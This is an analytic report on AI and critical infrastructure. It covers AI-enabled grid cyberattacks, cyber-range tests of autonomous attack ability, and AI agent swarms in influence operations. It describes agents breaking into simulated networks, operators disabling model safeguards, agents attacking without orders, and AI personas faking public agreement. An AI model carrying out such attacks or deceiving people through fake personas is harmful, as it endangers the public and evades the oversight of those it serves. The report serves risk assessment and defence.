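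True separation means paying for much of the equipment twice. Duffy has asked Congress for about $50 billion on top of the $12.5 billion it has already approved for air traffic control, although much of this would pay for buildings and other upgrades rather than a separate network. AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that congressional auditors found no reliable estimate of the programme's full cost, a finding Duffy disputes. His plans include a common software platform for air traffic facilities, which should be easier to maintain than the current mix of systems but would also be a new component that those facilities share.

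Staged rollout failed to catch the FAA's problem, as it had failed to catch Microsoft's dormant defect. L3Harris had installed the same kind of router at least 68 times without trouble, but there would be a one-in-twenty chance of 68 successes in a row even if the true chance of a serious problem were about 4% per installation. The calculation treats all the sites as alike, and El Dorado was unusual because of its faulty fibre. The Amarillo router had been in place for three weeks before it malfunctioned, so time in service did not guarantee reliability either.

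Going slowly also keeps old and new equipment side by side for longer. By November 2026 the FAA and its partners had converted more than 70% of the planned lines from copper to fibre, and the trouble arose where the old and new equipment met. A slow rollout of AI will create a similar mix, and a grid in which half the operators use AI agents and half do not may fail in ways that neither an all-human grid nor a fully automated one would. Pausing the rollout, as the FAA has done with the new routers, prevents a repeat but leaves the oldest equipment in service.

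Governments have begun to give advice specific to AI. In December 2025, cyber security agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as valves and switches. The agencies want human oversight of AI in these systems and ways for it to fail safely. The advice is sensible and agrees with what Tapia and colleagues recommend, but it is voluntary. A large electricity company can assign a team to it, but a small water utility may have one person for all its computers, which makes doing without AI the cheapest way to comply.

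The European Union's AI Act goes further, but the relevant duties have not yet taken effect. The Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. Suppliers of such AI will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

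The delay gives companies and standards bodies time to prepare, and hurried compliance might have produced more paperwork than safety. But control systems often stay in use for decades, and the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Equipment a utility buys during the extra 16 months could therefore be exempt for much of its life.

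### When an outage becomes a catastrophe

A long outage can easily reach the legal threshold for catastrophe through financial losses alone. The November ground stop cancelled 18,000 flights, so it would have cost $1 billion if airlines and passengers together lost about $56,000 per cancellation, or roughly $370 per seat on a 150-seat aircraft. But the outage is not known to have killed anyone, and most people would not call it a catastrophe.

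Air traffic can stop safely. Once the aircraft in the air have landed, a longer outage costs more money but puts few additional lives at risk. Electricity and water networks have no safe way to stop, because hospitals still need power and people still need to drink. Generators and water tanks can meet those needs only until the fuel and water run out.

During the Texas frost of 2021, the grid's operator cut off millions of customers to prevent a complete collapse, as in the ten-line example but on a vast scale. It later said that the grid had come within five minutes of a total blackout, from which recovery could have taken weeks. The cuts prevented this, but they lasted for days in freezing weather, and the state's health department counted 246 deaths from the storm. A regional emergency can therefore pass the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in American AI laws without any AI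 service failing.

An outage would kill far more people only if it outlasted the reserves of a large population. Repair time therefore matters at least as much as the size of the first failure. Most power stations need outside electricity to restart, engineers need communications to coordinate repairs, and fuel deliveries need working pumps. If these fail together, repairs slow down just as the reserves are running out. Repairs would be slower still if the crews had come to rely on an AI service whose data centre had no power.

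Accidents seldom disable a network and the means of repairing it at the same time. Of the cases here, Texas came closest, and even there operators could still monitor and control the grid. This is the best argument for the resilience view of accidental failures, which holds that people can usually restore service while reserves last. The argument is weaker for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can also target the repair work.

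## Whether AI agents could carry out a catastrophic attack on infrastructure

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the British research organisation GovAI, examines a deliberate attack that does $100 billion in damage and how this scenario should inform the testing of AI. GovAI concludes that organising attacks on many targets is a bigger obstacle for attackers than any particular technical skill. A large group of cooperating AI agents might do some of that organising.

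### The size of a $100 billion blackout

GovAI estimates that an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion in damage. That is $1,000 per person, or about $6 per person for each hour without power.

No recorded cyberattack on a power grid comes close to the scale of GovAI's scenario. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) reports that Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours in 2015. If "several" means four, that is about 800,000 person-hours without power. GovAI's scenario involves nearly 17 billion, about 21,000 times as many, which is consistent with GovAI's statement that the scenario exceeds any recorded grid cyberattack by four orders of magnitude.

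Estimates of the cost in dollars are rougher. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* describes a scenario by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge in which hackers black out 15 states and Washington, D.C. The blackout affects 93 million people, slightly fewer than in GovAI's scenario, but costs $243 billion, and more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. The cost depends heavily on how long the power stays off and what else stops working. For example, a household loses very little if its refrigerator is off for a few hours, but can lose all the food in it after a few days.

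At GovAI's average cost, a far smaller attack would do the $1 billion of damage that American state laws treat as catastrophic. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a risk model for a regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers. If each customer is a household of 2.5 people, a week without power would cost about $1.25 billion. Attackers would need only one target, but they would have to keep all its customers without power for the whole week. That would still be about 260 times the disruption of the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

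### Why many targets are harder than one

GovAI considered two routes to the larger blackout. Attackers could physically damage essential grid equipment, or they could set off a cascade and then prevent operators from restoring power. GovAI did not find a single narrow technical bottleneck on either route that AI might suddenly remove. Instead, attackers seem to lack operational capacity, the ability to organise many people, skills and steps against dozens to hundreds of targets at once.

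The American grid has more than 7,300 power plants and over 600,000 miles of high-voltage line, according to *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* by CSIS, a policy research centre in Washington. CSIS considers the grid's size and fragmented regulation weaknesses because some parts are bound to be poorly protected. But fragmentation also makes more work for an attacker, because a method that works at one company may fail at the next.

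Extra attempts can make a large attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack needs 50 successes, and each attempt independently has a 90% chance of working. With only 50 attempts, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9^50, or about one in 200. With 60 attempts, the chance of at least 50 successes is about 97%. A human organisation would need more skilled staff to make the extra attempts, whereas software agents can be copied.

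Extra attempts also give defenders more chances to notice an intrusion. If they discover one intrusion in twenty before the attack begins, the chance that all 60 intrusions stay hidden is 0.95^60, or less than 5%, and a single discovery may be enough to warn everyone else. These figures are invented and assume that the targets are independent. Copying agents would probably help an attacker much less if the agents were easy to detect.

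### The case for a $10 billion threshold

AI developers and governments want to know which model abilities should trigger expensive safeguards. GovAI thinks the ability to cause the $100 billion blackout is a poor trigger for safeguards aimed only at that scenario. An AI that let fairly unskilled people black out a third of the country would probably already pose worse dangers in other fields. The leading states may already be able to cause such a blackout, and outside active conflict the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them, so it is unclear how much AI would change the risk from them.

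Attacks causing $10 billion in losses appear "qualitatively easier" to GovAI and may give more useful thresholds. At the same average cost per person per hour, $10 billion means 10 million people without power for a week, or 100 million for about 17 hours. That is still about 2,000 times the disruption of the 2015 attack in Ukraine, so a safeguard introduced only once a model can carry out such an attack may not come early.

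Outside the grid, such damage has already happened. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* puts the cost of NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, at more than $10 billion. It halted the shipping company Maersk for a week. NotPetya spread by itself between Windows computers that lacked a security update, so its makers did not have to organise a separate attack on each victim. They needed much less operational capacity because the victims shared the same software, which is also how the damage spread in the CrowdStrike outage. Control systems in power grids vary more than office computers do, which gives them some protection. Electricity companies will lose part of that protection if they come to rely on the same few AI services.

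*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that developers' thresholds for cyber risk usually lack a specific threat model, and that governments' thresholds are vague. GovAI's analysis improves on these thresholds because it identifies things a tester could measure, including how many targets an attacker can handle at once and for how long.

### Whether agents could supply the capacity

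In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks but could not yet carry out an attack autonomously. Within ten months, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had shown that they could, at least on simulated networks.

AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networases in which a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. By May, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around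 industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

Both of those networks contained flaws that AISI had planted. Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, has stronger security and no planted route in, so models have to find weaknesses that its designers did not know about. Despite its name, it represents a research company, not a power company. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

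Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A hundred runs at that price would cost less than $17,000, which the small criminal group described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling*, with about ten members and $1 million, could easily afford. Rob T. Lee's objection that agents are expensive to run therefore applies less to a short attack than to a botnet that has to run indefinitely.

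*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a shortage of skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of cyberattacks, and that frontier AI is removing this limit. In July, Britain's energy minister, Michael Shanks, warned that fairly small groups can now find weaknesses that once took the resources of a state and sometimes years of work to find, according to Oil Review's Ukrainian article *ШІ прискорює пошук вразливостей енергосистеми для малих хакерських груп* (2026).

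Evidence from real attacks is thinner. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 as the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic said the attackers targeted about thirty organisations and got into only a few. That is within GovAI's "dozens", so the campaign is probably the closest real case to the capacity in question. But spies can attack targets one at a time and still benefit if most attempts fail, whereas a national blackout requires many attacks to succeed at about the same time. Booz Allen goes further and declares that autonomous attack "has arrived", a claim to treat with some caution because the company sells cyber security services to the American government.

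In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked against one company, and METR's investigators found plenty of poor coordination even with a single target. No public case has shown agents coordinating many separate attacks.

In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), former American officials say that a series of smaller cyberattacks could be just as dangerous as one big one. Agents that can only attack targets one after another would be well suited to such a campaign. However, defenders would have time to learn between attacks, and people cut off in one region could get help from other regions.

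### What still limits attackers

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the Zero Energy test, and the range had automated protection but nobody watching it. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that they also do not show that a model could escape the notice of a capable security team.

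Haigh also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted by The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both sets of remarks can be right, because a large grid company with an overnight security team is a harder target than Zero Energy, and a small water utility may be an easier one.

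Breaking into a company's office computers is also different from controlling its machinery. The security firm Frenos gave ten models information about industrial systems and asked for attack plans. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5–92.9% of attempts. But the models' plans sometimes left out critical steps or relied on access the models did not have, and Frenos did not show that the models could carry out a plan without human direction. In January 2026, attackers who used Claude against a Mexican water utility failed to reach its controls.

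Damaging equipment doesn't necessarily cause a blackout. In December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at Polish energy sites without causing one, according to a US government warning relayed by the blog CoderLegion's *AI Vs Nation*. Attacks on simpler machinery have been more successful. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* describes how hackers interfered with refrigeration at French supermarkets in October 2026, heating some units above 50°C and forcing shops to throw food away. Suspected attacks in several other European countries followed in November. The article does not attribute these attacks to AI, but they show that people can cause physical damage at many sites where the equipment is poorly protected.

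According to McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, the United States has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. But a state that had gained access would have good reason to save it for a crisis, so this record offers only limited reassurance. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* assumes such a strategy in its model of an attack on a large part of the grid, where the attacking state wants to be able to cause billions of dollars in losses quickly without making retaliation certain. If real states think this way, GovAI's $10 billion attack would be more useful to them than the $100 billion one.

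States could abandon restraint in a war, when they may already expect the worst from their opponents. Their restraint also depends on the victim knowing whom to blame, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that stealthier attacks would weaken the threat of retaliation. Criminals have a different reason to hold back, since they usually want a ransom from a company that can still pay. Neither reason applies to agents that attack without anyone's orders, as OpenAI's did in July.

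### Keeping the strongest models from attackers

A developer can release its most capable model only to selected users, or release it widely with safeguards that refuse dangerous requests. Either measure gives defenders time, but perhaps not much. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI compared leading closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best recent open models roughly matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, whereas the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it.

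If the same gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, an open model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is speculative because AISI made its comparison before any open model had matched even the April 2026 jump in ability, and it cautions that the result does not predict whether one will.

Restrictions can also hurt defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that a country cut off from advanced models loses defensive capability just as the threat grows. Developers have responded by giving some defenders early access. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which 12 large technology companies use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software before attackers find them. OpenAI plans to use its Daybreak programme to widen access and loosen its safeguards for cyber security work. Such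 programmes depend on developers choosing users well, because attackers could also use a tool that finds flaws.

Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) think Anthropic exaggerated how unusual its model was, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well in a range of cyber tests. This is a better argument against relying on one company's restraint than against Glasswing, because the flaws Mythos Preview found needed repair whether or not another model could have found them. POWER magazine's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model had already found thousands of unknown flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls and critical infrastructure.

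### Why infrastructure is slow to repair

Installing a software fix usually takes longer at an electricity company than in a web browser, which can update itself overnight. The company usually has to test the fix on matching equipment, wait for planned maintenance and perhaps send a technician to every substation. Some control systems are decades old, and their makers may no longer support them. The company also has good reason to be careful, because a bad installation can itself cause an outage, as apparently happened with one router in Arkansas.

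Haigh wants organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days" and to disconnect old systems that they cannot repair or monitor. An insurance office could probably do both, but a water company may rely on one of those old systems to run its pumps.

AI that finds more flaws can leave an operator with a longer list of unfinished repairs. Suppose a company can safely install ten repairs a month. It keeps up if eight new ones arrive each month, but if AI raises that number to 15, the backlog grows by five a month and reaches 60 after a year. Attackers may be able to work out the flaws from the published repairs. The company can reduce the danger by doing the most serious repairs first, but it would need more installation capacity to clear the backlog. Project Glasswing should help more with equipment still in development, because the maker can correct a flaw before the equipment is installed.

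An American executive order of June 2026 set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the federal government and AI companies to coordinate repairs, according to S&P Global. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. The channel may deliver warnings sooner, but a utility with one computer specialist still has only one person to act on them. Such a utility would benefit more from money for staff and test equipment than from another list of flaws.

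### Making a successful attack less harmful

Separating office networks from the computers that run machinery limits what an intruder can reach. Frenos recommends this separation, and it may be why the attack in Mexico failed, although the reports do not establish the cause. AI services tend to weaken the separation because they need data from the machinery and sometimes send instructions back. An operator can send readings to a forecasting service without letting any commands in, but a service that controls batteries or pumps has to be able to send commands.

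Spreading electricity generation across many solar panels and batteries should also help. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, argues that attackers would then have to disrupt far more targets to cause a blackout, and so would need more operational capacity. This advantage depends on the devices being controlled independently. If a single company's AI service controls a hundred thousand home batteries, they may amount to one target. Shanks, the British minister, favours balancing supply and demand locally, which could keep essential customers supplied when the central system fails.

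Spare equipment and practised restoration work even against attacks that nobody foresaw. At GovAI's average cost, restoring power to 100 million people after 17 hours instead of a week would reduce the damage from $100 billion to $10 billion. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace, so a shared stock of spares is valuable against attacks that destroy equipment. However, the stock is expensive, and one model of transformer will not fit every site. Practice matters more against the other route in GovAI's analysis, in which attackers would have to keep the power off while alert engineers tried to restore it.

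Britain's cyber security strategy for the energy sector, published in May 2026, calls for regular tests of response and recovery plans. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* criticises the American government's central leadership and coordination between agencies during smaller cyberattacks, and recommends a single lead organisation with more authority. A drill in which several electricity companies lose power and communications at the same time would probably reveal more than separate drills at each company. Spending on such preparation is easy to defend even if fears about AI prove exaggerated, because storms and accidents also cause blackouts.

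### Evidence that the limit had gone

AISI is developing cyber ranges with active defences. It would be important if agents still succeeded when skilled people were watching the network and alarms had consequences. Researchers would then need to test agents on several industrial networks at once, each with different equipment, in a closed simulation where operators are trying to restore service. Repeated success on individual office networks would not be enough to show that agents could carry out a catastrophic attack, however cheap the runs became.

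The most useful measure would be how many networks a human team of fixed size can keep disrupted with and without AI. AISI has not measured how much the models it tested would help a human attacker. If AI let a team of ten keep two networks disrupted instead of one, limited operational capacity would still be a serious obstacle to a national blackout. That obstacle would be largely gone if the team could keep fifty disrupted, but developers should have acted before then, at whatever lower number corresponds to $10 billion in damage.

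Outside the laboratory, the clearest sign that AI agents could carry out a catastrophic attack would be a group without state backing causing long power cuts at several companies at once. The NCSC considers it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. Such an attack could be very damaging, but it would need only one victim, so it would be weak evidence of the ability to coordinate attacks on dozens. If agents' success rates fell sharply once defenders joined the tests, or once each network needed a different approach, GovAI's constraint would still hold, and the Zero Energy result would be a poor guide to the risk of a national blackout.

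## Groups of AI agents in public information channels

Blacking out a third of a country requires dozens of break-ins to succeed at about the same time. But if a platform deletes half of a propaganda campaign's fake accounts, the other half can keep posting while the operator opens more. AI agents that coordinate imperfectly could therefore be useful for influencing the public well before they could disable a power grid. It is less clear how much harm they would do, because a false message has no direct effect on people who never see it, and often little on those who do.

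### How an AI swarm differs from a bot network

Governments and companies ran fake accounts long before generative AI. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software bots as repetitive and bad at conversation, and human operators as more convincing but slow and expensive. AI first improved the bots. In July 2024, American authorities seized two domain names and searched 968 social media accounts that Russian actors had used for an "AI-enhanced" bot farm, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024).

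An AI swarm is a group of coordinated, persistent AI-run accounts that adapt to the people they address. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) adds that a swarm needs little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once. Suppose an operator wants to stop a new railway. One account might spend months in a group for retired engineers, complaining about the cost and remembering earlier conversations. Another might pose as a young parent who worries about noise. If complaints about noise get more replies, other accounts can take up the subject in their own words, without anyone writing a script.

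Much AI propaganda falls short of this. For example, a large number of AI-written posts published on a fixed schedule is still only a bot network. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI propaganda into four levels. At the first, people use AI to write or translate posts. At the second, people direct a set of fake personas. At the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals themselves.

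AI agents seem to need very little help to coordinate. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) simulated a social network of 50 AI agents, ten of which were instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other forty played ordinary users. When the ten campaigners were told only their goal, 82% of their reposts were of one another's posts, presumably because those posts promoted the same message. When they were also told who their teammates were, this rose to 96%. Letting them discuss and vote on strategy every five rounds left the share about the same, at 94%.

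Planning helped more with spreading the hashtag. It appeared in 42% of original posts when the campaigners knew only their goal, 47% when they knew their teammates and 54% when they planned together. But each setting had only three runs, and the campaigners' audience didn't become more diverse. Olejnik and colleagues have since run simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents, so size is no longer an obstacle to such experiments. Their results measure changes in simulated users, and they make clear that these results do not estimate how far a campaign would persuade real people.

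### False agreement

The most important harm Schroeder and colleagues describe is a false appearance of agreement. People often judge what is true, or at least what it is acceptable to say, by what others seem to think. This is usually sensible. If twenty strangers each report that a bridge is closed, it probably is, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake separately. The average guess of a crowd can beat an expert's if the guesses are independent.

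When a swarm of a thousand AI-run accounts follows one operator's aim, the accounts together provide about as much evidence as one account. A reader who sees different names, histories and writing styles cannot easily tell that the accounts are not independent, and may give them the weight of a thousand people.

Public debate is especially easy to distort in small communities. Suppose 200 people regularly comment in a town's online forum, and 60 of them (30%) oppose a proposed railway. Adding 90 fake accounts that oppose it would create an apparent majority of 150 out of 290, or 52%. The same 90 accounts would barely change the apparent balance of opinion in a national debate with millions of participants. In the town, some real supporters of the railway may then keep quiet, and some undecided people may join what looks like the winning side. If so, some of the apparent agreement becomes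 real, and deleting the fake accounts will not undo it.

Schroeder and colleagues list several other harms. A swarm could tell different communities different stories, which would make compromise between them harder. It could harass a journalist or election official with thousands of seemingly unrelated messages until the target withdrew from public life. It could encourage some groups to vote and discourage others. If feeds filled up with AI-written posts, users might listen only to people who were already famous.

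Schroeder and colleagues call these projections conditional. They expect the harm to depend on how platforms rank posts and on whether people turn to smaller groups or professional journalism instead. The paper makes a good case that each mechanism could work, but doesn't estimate how often or how strongly.

### AI services that confirm one another's errors

False agreement can also arise unintentionally. In March 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot answered that Google had shut down its rival chatbot, Bard. Bing cited a news article about a tweet that showed Bard making the same claim. Bard had taken the claim from a joke on an internet forum. The joke looked like a sourced fact after it had passed through two AI services and a news site.

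When AI services use each other's published answers as sources, they can mistake repetitions for separate evidence. Suppose a service initially gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and a typical independent report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report should raise the probability to about 31%, and five independent reports should raise it to about 99%. But if four of the five are AI-written summaries of the other one, the probability should still be about 31%. A service that counts each web page as a separate report would put it at about 99%, even though the claim is probably false. Once that service publishes its answer, the next service finds six reports instead of five.

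Asking another company's AI service for a second opinion helps less than it seems to, because that service may search the same pages, and leading models make many of the same errors even without searching. People also increasingly ask AI services to settle arguments on social media, where each answer becomes another post that people and machines can quote.

The simulation by Orlando and colleagues gives a small indication of how AI agents respond to repetition. One campaigner agent's stated reason for reposting a message was that several teammates had already engaged with it. Of the politically sympathetic simulated users who took up the hashtag, more than 80% did so after seeing ten of the campaigners' posts. These users were also language models, so the experiment is weak evidence about people but more relevant to a world in which AI services read one another's posts. Even there, the evidence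 is limited because using a hashtag is not the same as accepting a factual claim.

There is better evidence that propagandists try to exploit the habit. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. The network is probably aimed at the software that collects text for AI models. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in models' training data. Further training on such material made open-weight models more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. The material can therefore influence a model, but it is harder to establish how much a given website affects a commercial service, which may filter its data.

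A false report that spreads by accident is probably easier to correct than one spread deliberately, because nobody is working to keep it in circulation. For many claims, such as whether a company has discontinued a product, an authoritative source also soon confirms or denies the report. The danger is greater for claims that are hard to check and during fast-moving events, when the first report may be the only one for hours. An AI service could reduce the danger by tracing reports to their original sources and counting those sources instead of the pages that repeat them. This is difficult when an article does not name its source, which is common in AI-written summaries.

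### Whether AI persuades better than people

Many agents can create a false appearance of agreement, but a single agent can also try to change one person's mind in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and other universities first released it in June 2026. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

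In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by about 14 points more than the non-political chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and preparing for about eight hours. After eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

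The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. A debater took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were bad at noticing which claims were false, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

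This finding matters for swarms because an account that posts 300 words within a second is obviously automated. An agent that slows down to pass as a person loses its measured advantage over a good debater. An operator could still run thousands of agents that argue as well as a good debater, and no organisation could afford to hire that many people with the same ability.

AI was also better than professional canvassers at getting people to act. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

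Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect, originally 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, though a swarm could contact the same people every week. The experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would have a cumulative effect or merely annoy people.

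The number of people agents can reach is a greater limit. If agents had one such conversation with one in every hundred adults in a country of 50 million adults, average opinion across the country would move by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points some months later. Even this small shift would take about 117,000 hours of people's attention, and participants in the study were paid for theirs. A campaign could matter more if it focused on the few thousand voters who would decide a close election, but it would have to identify them and get them to talk.

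### Campaigns on real platforms

In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used its Claude model to run more than 100 political personas, and that the model had decided when they should comment, like or repost, as well as writing for them. None of the content went viral.

The strongest claims about agents concern campaigns in 2026. American officials and security researchers told the *New York Times* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents on social media. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns* reports that the agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. The agents ran on freely available Chinese models, and in most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards. Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns*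 (2026) reports that the campaigns were relatively crude but that agents handled nearly the entire process.

One of the Israeli cases is unusually well documented because the company involved admitted part of it. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm, bought about 10,000 accounts, and its agents operated about 1,000 of them during arguments over Israel's elections. The agents chose the topics and wrote the posts, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him. IntelEye calls this a defensive research experiment and accepts that it should have told the platforms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said its automated systems had removed most of the accounts.

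The Iranian campaign looks less novel in Meta's description. World Israel News' *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users* (2026) describes what is apparently the same network, made up of four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts. Only some of its content was AI-generated. About 79,400 accounts followed its meme pages, a large audience for such a small network, but Proto Thema's *Η Meta «ξήλωσε» ιρανικό δίκτυο προπαγάνδας που χρησιμοποιούσε AI* reports that Meta considered the engagement "meaningful but limited". The operators asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate, but none did. The officials may know things that Meta did not publish, but they spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check how much the agents did alone.

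OpenAI's reports describe operations in which people remain in charge. In February 2026 the company banned accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media brand. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* describes how one request to ChatGPT produced seven posts for six X accounts. Views per post ranged from 57 to over 150,000. The accounts had between 827 and more than 600,000 followers, so account size seems to have mattered more than the quality of the AI's writing.

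A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August had built a fake research institute. Avcıoğlu (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’*, reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. Most of its social media posts had few views, though some associated Telegram channels had 10,000–20,000 subscribers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers Russian and Iranian operations that used false journalists and a think tank. These fronts may be more useful to an operation than many more anonymous accounts, because a busy editor or an AI service might cite an institute.

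In October 2026, after the reports about Iran and China, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Their finding is compatible with those reports if "fully autonomous" means that agents adapt and sustain a whole campaign, and "at scale" means more than a thousand active accounts. IntelEye's agents could be on the third level of the ladder if they learned from the responses they received, but the published details do not establish that they did. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect the more immediate danger to be mixed operations, in which AI supplies volume and translation and people supply judgement, local knowledge and trusted accounts. The OpenAI cases fit that expectation well.

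### How much false information changes

Sceptics argue that false information reaches few people and changes few minds. Their best example is the Russian Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter during the 2016 American election. Gregory Eady and co-authors found in 2023 that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to its content, and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The people most exposed to such campaigns tend to be those who already agree, so a post can be popular without changing anyone's mind.

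Schroeder and colleagues cite the same study but draw a different lesson, that the cost and slowness of human labour limited the 2016 operation and that AI eases both limits. This is only partly convincing, because AI makes messages easier to produce, but a campaign also needs attention, and all the other easily produced messages compete for it. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly caution against overreading their own results. The number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its power to persuade, and AI does not obviously remove the limits that attention and existing attitudes place on lasting changes of opinion.

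A more serious reply is that lost trust matters more than changed opinions. The Russian operation also aimed to spread doubt, which a survey of voting intentions might not detect. People who believe that machines write much of what they read online may stop believing accurate reports and may dismiss real opponents as bots. An operator can then gain even from being caught, because news that a thousand accounts were fake gives readers a reason to doubt other accounts.

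Sceptics reply that trust in governments and the media was falling in many countries long before AI swarms, so a further fall would not by itself show that swarms had caused it. Some distrust is also healthy, because a reader who stops believing anonymous accounts and turns to a newspaper that corrects its mistakes becomes better informed. And if exposure of a small campaign can damage trust, so can exaggerated warnings about swarms, including those from researchers and officials who want to protect the public.

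The evidence so far favours the sceptics on opinions, but there is much less evidence about trust, because the persuasion experiments measured views on policies and donations to charity. Researchers could test the argument about trust by tracking similar online communities with and without a swarm, and measuring whether members still believed accurate local news and took part in discussions. A large difference would matter even if nobody had changed their mind about a candidate.

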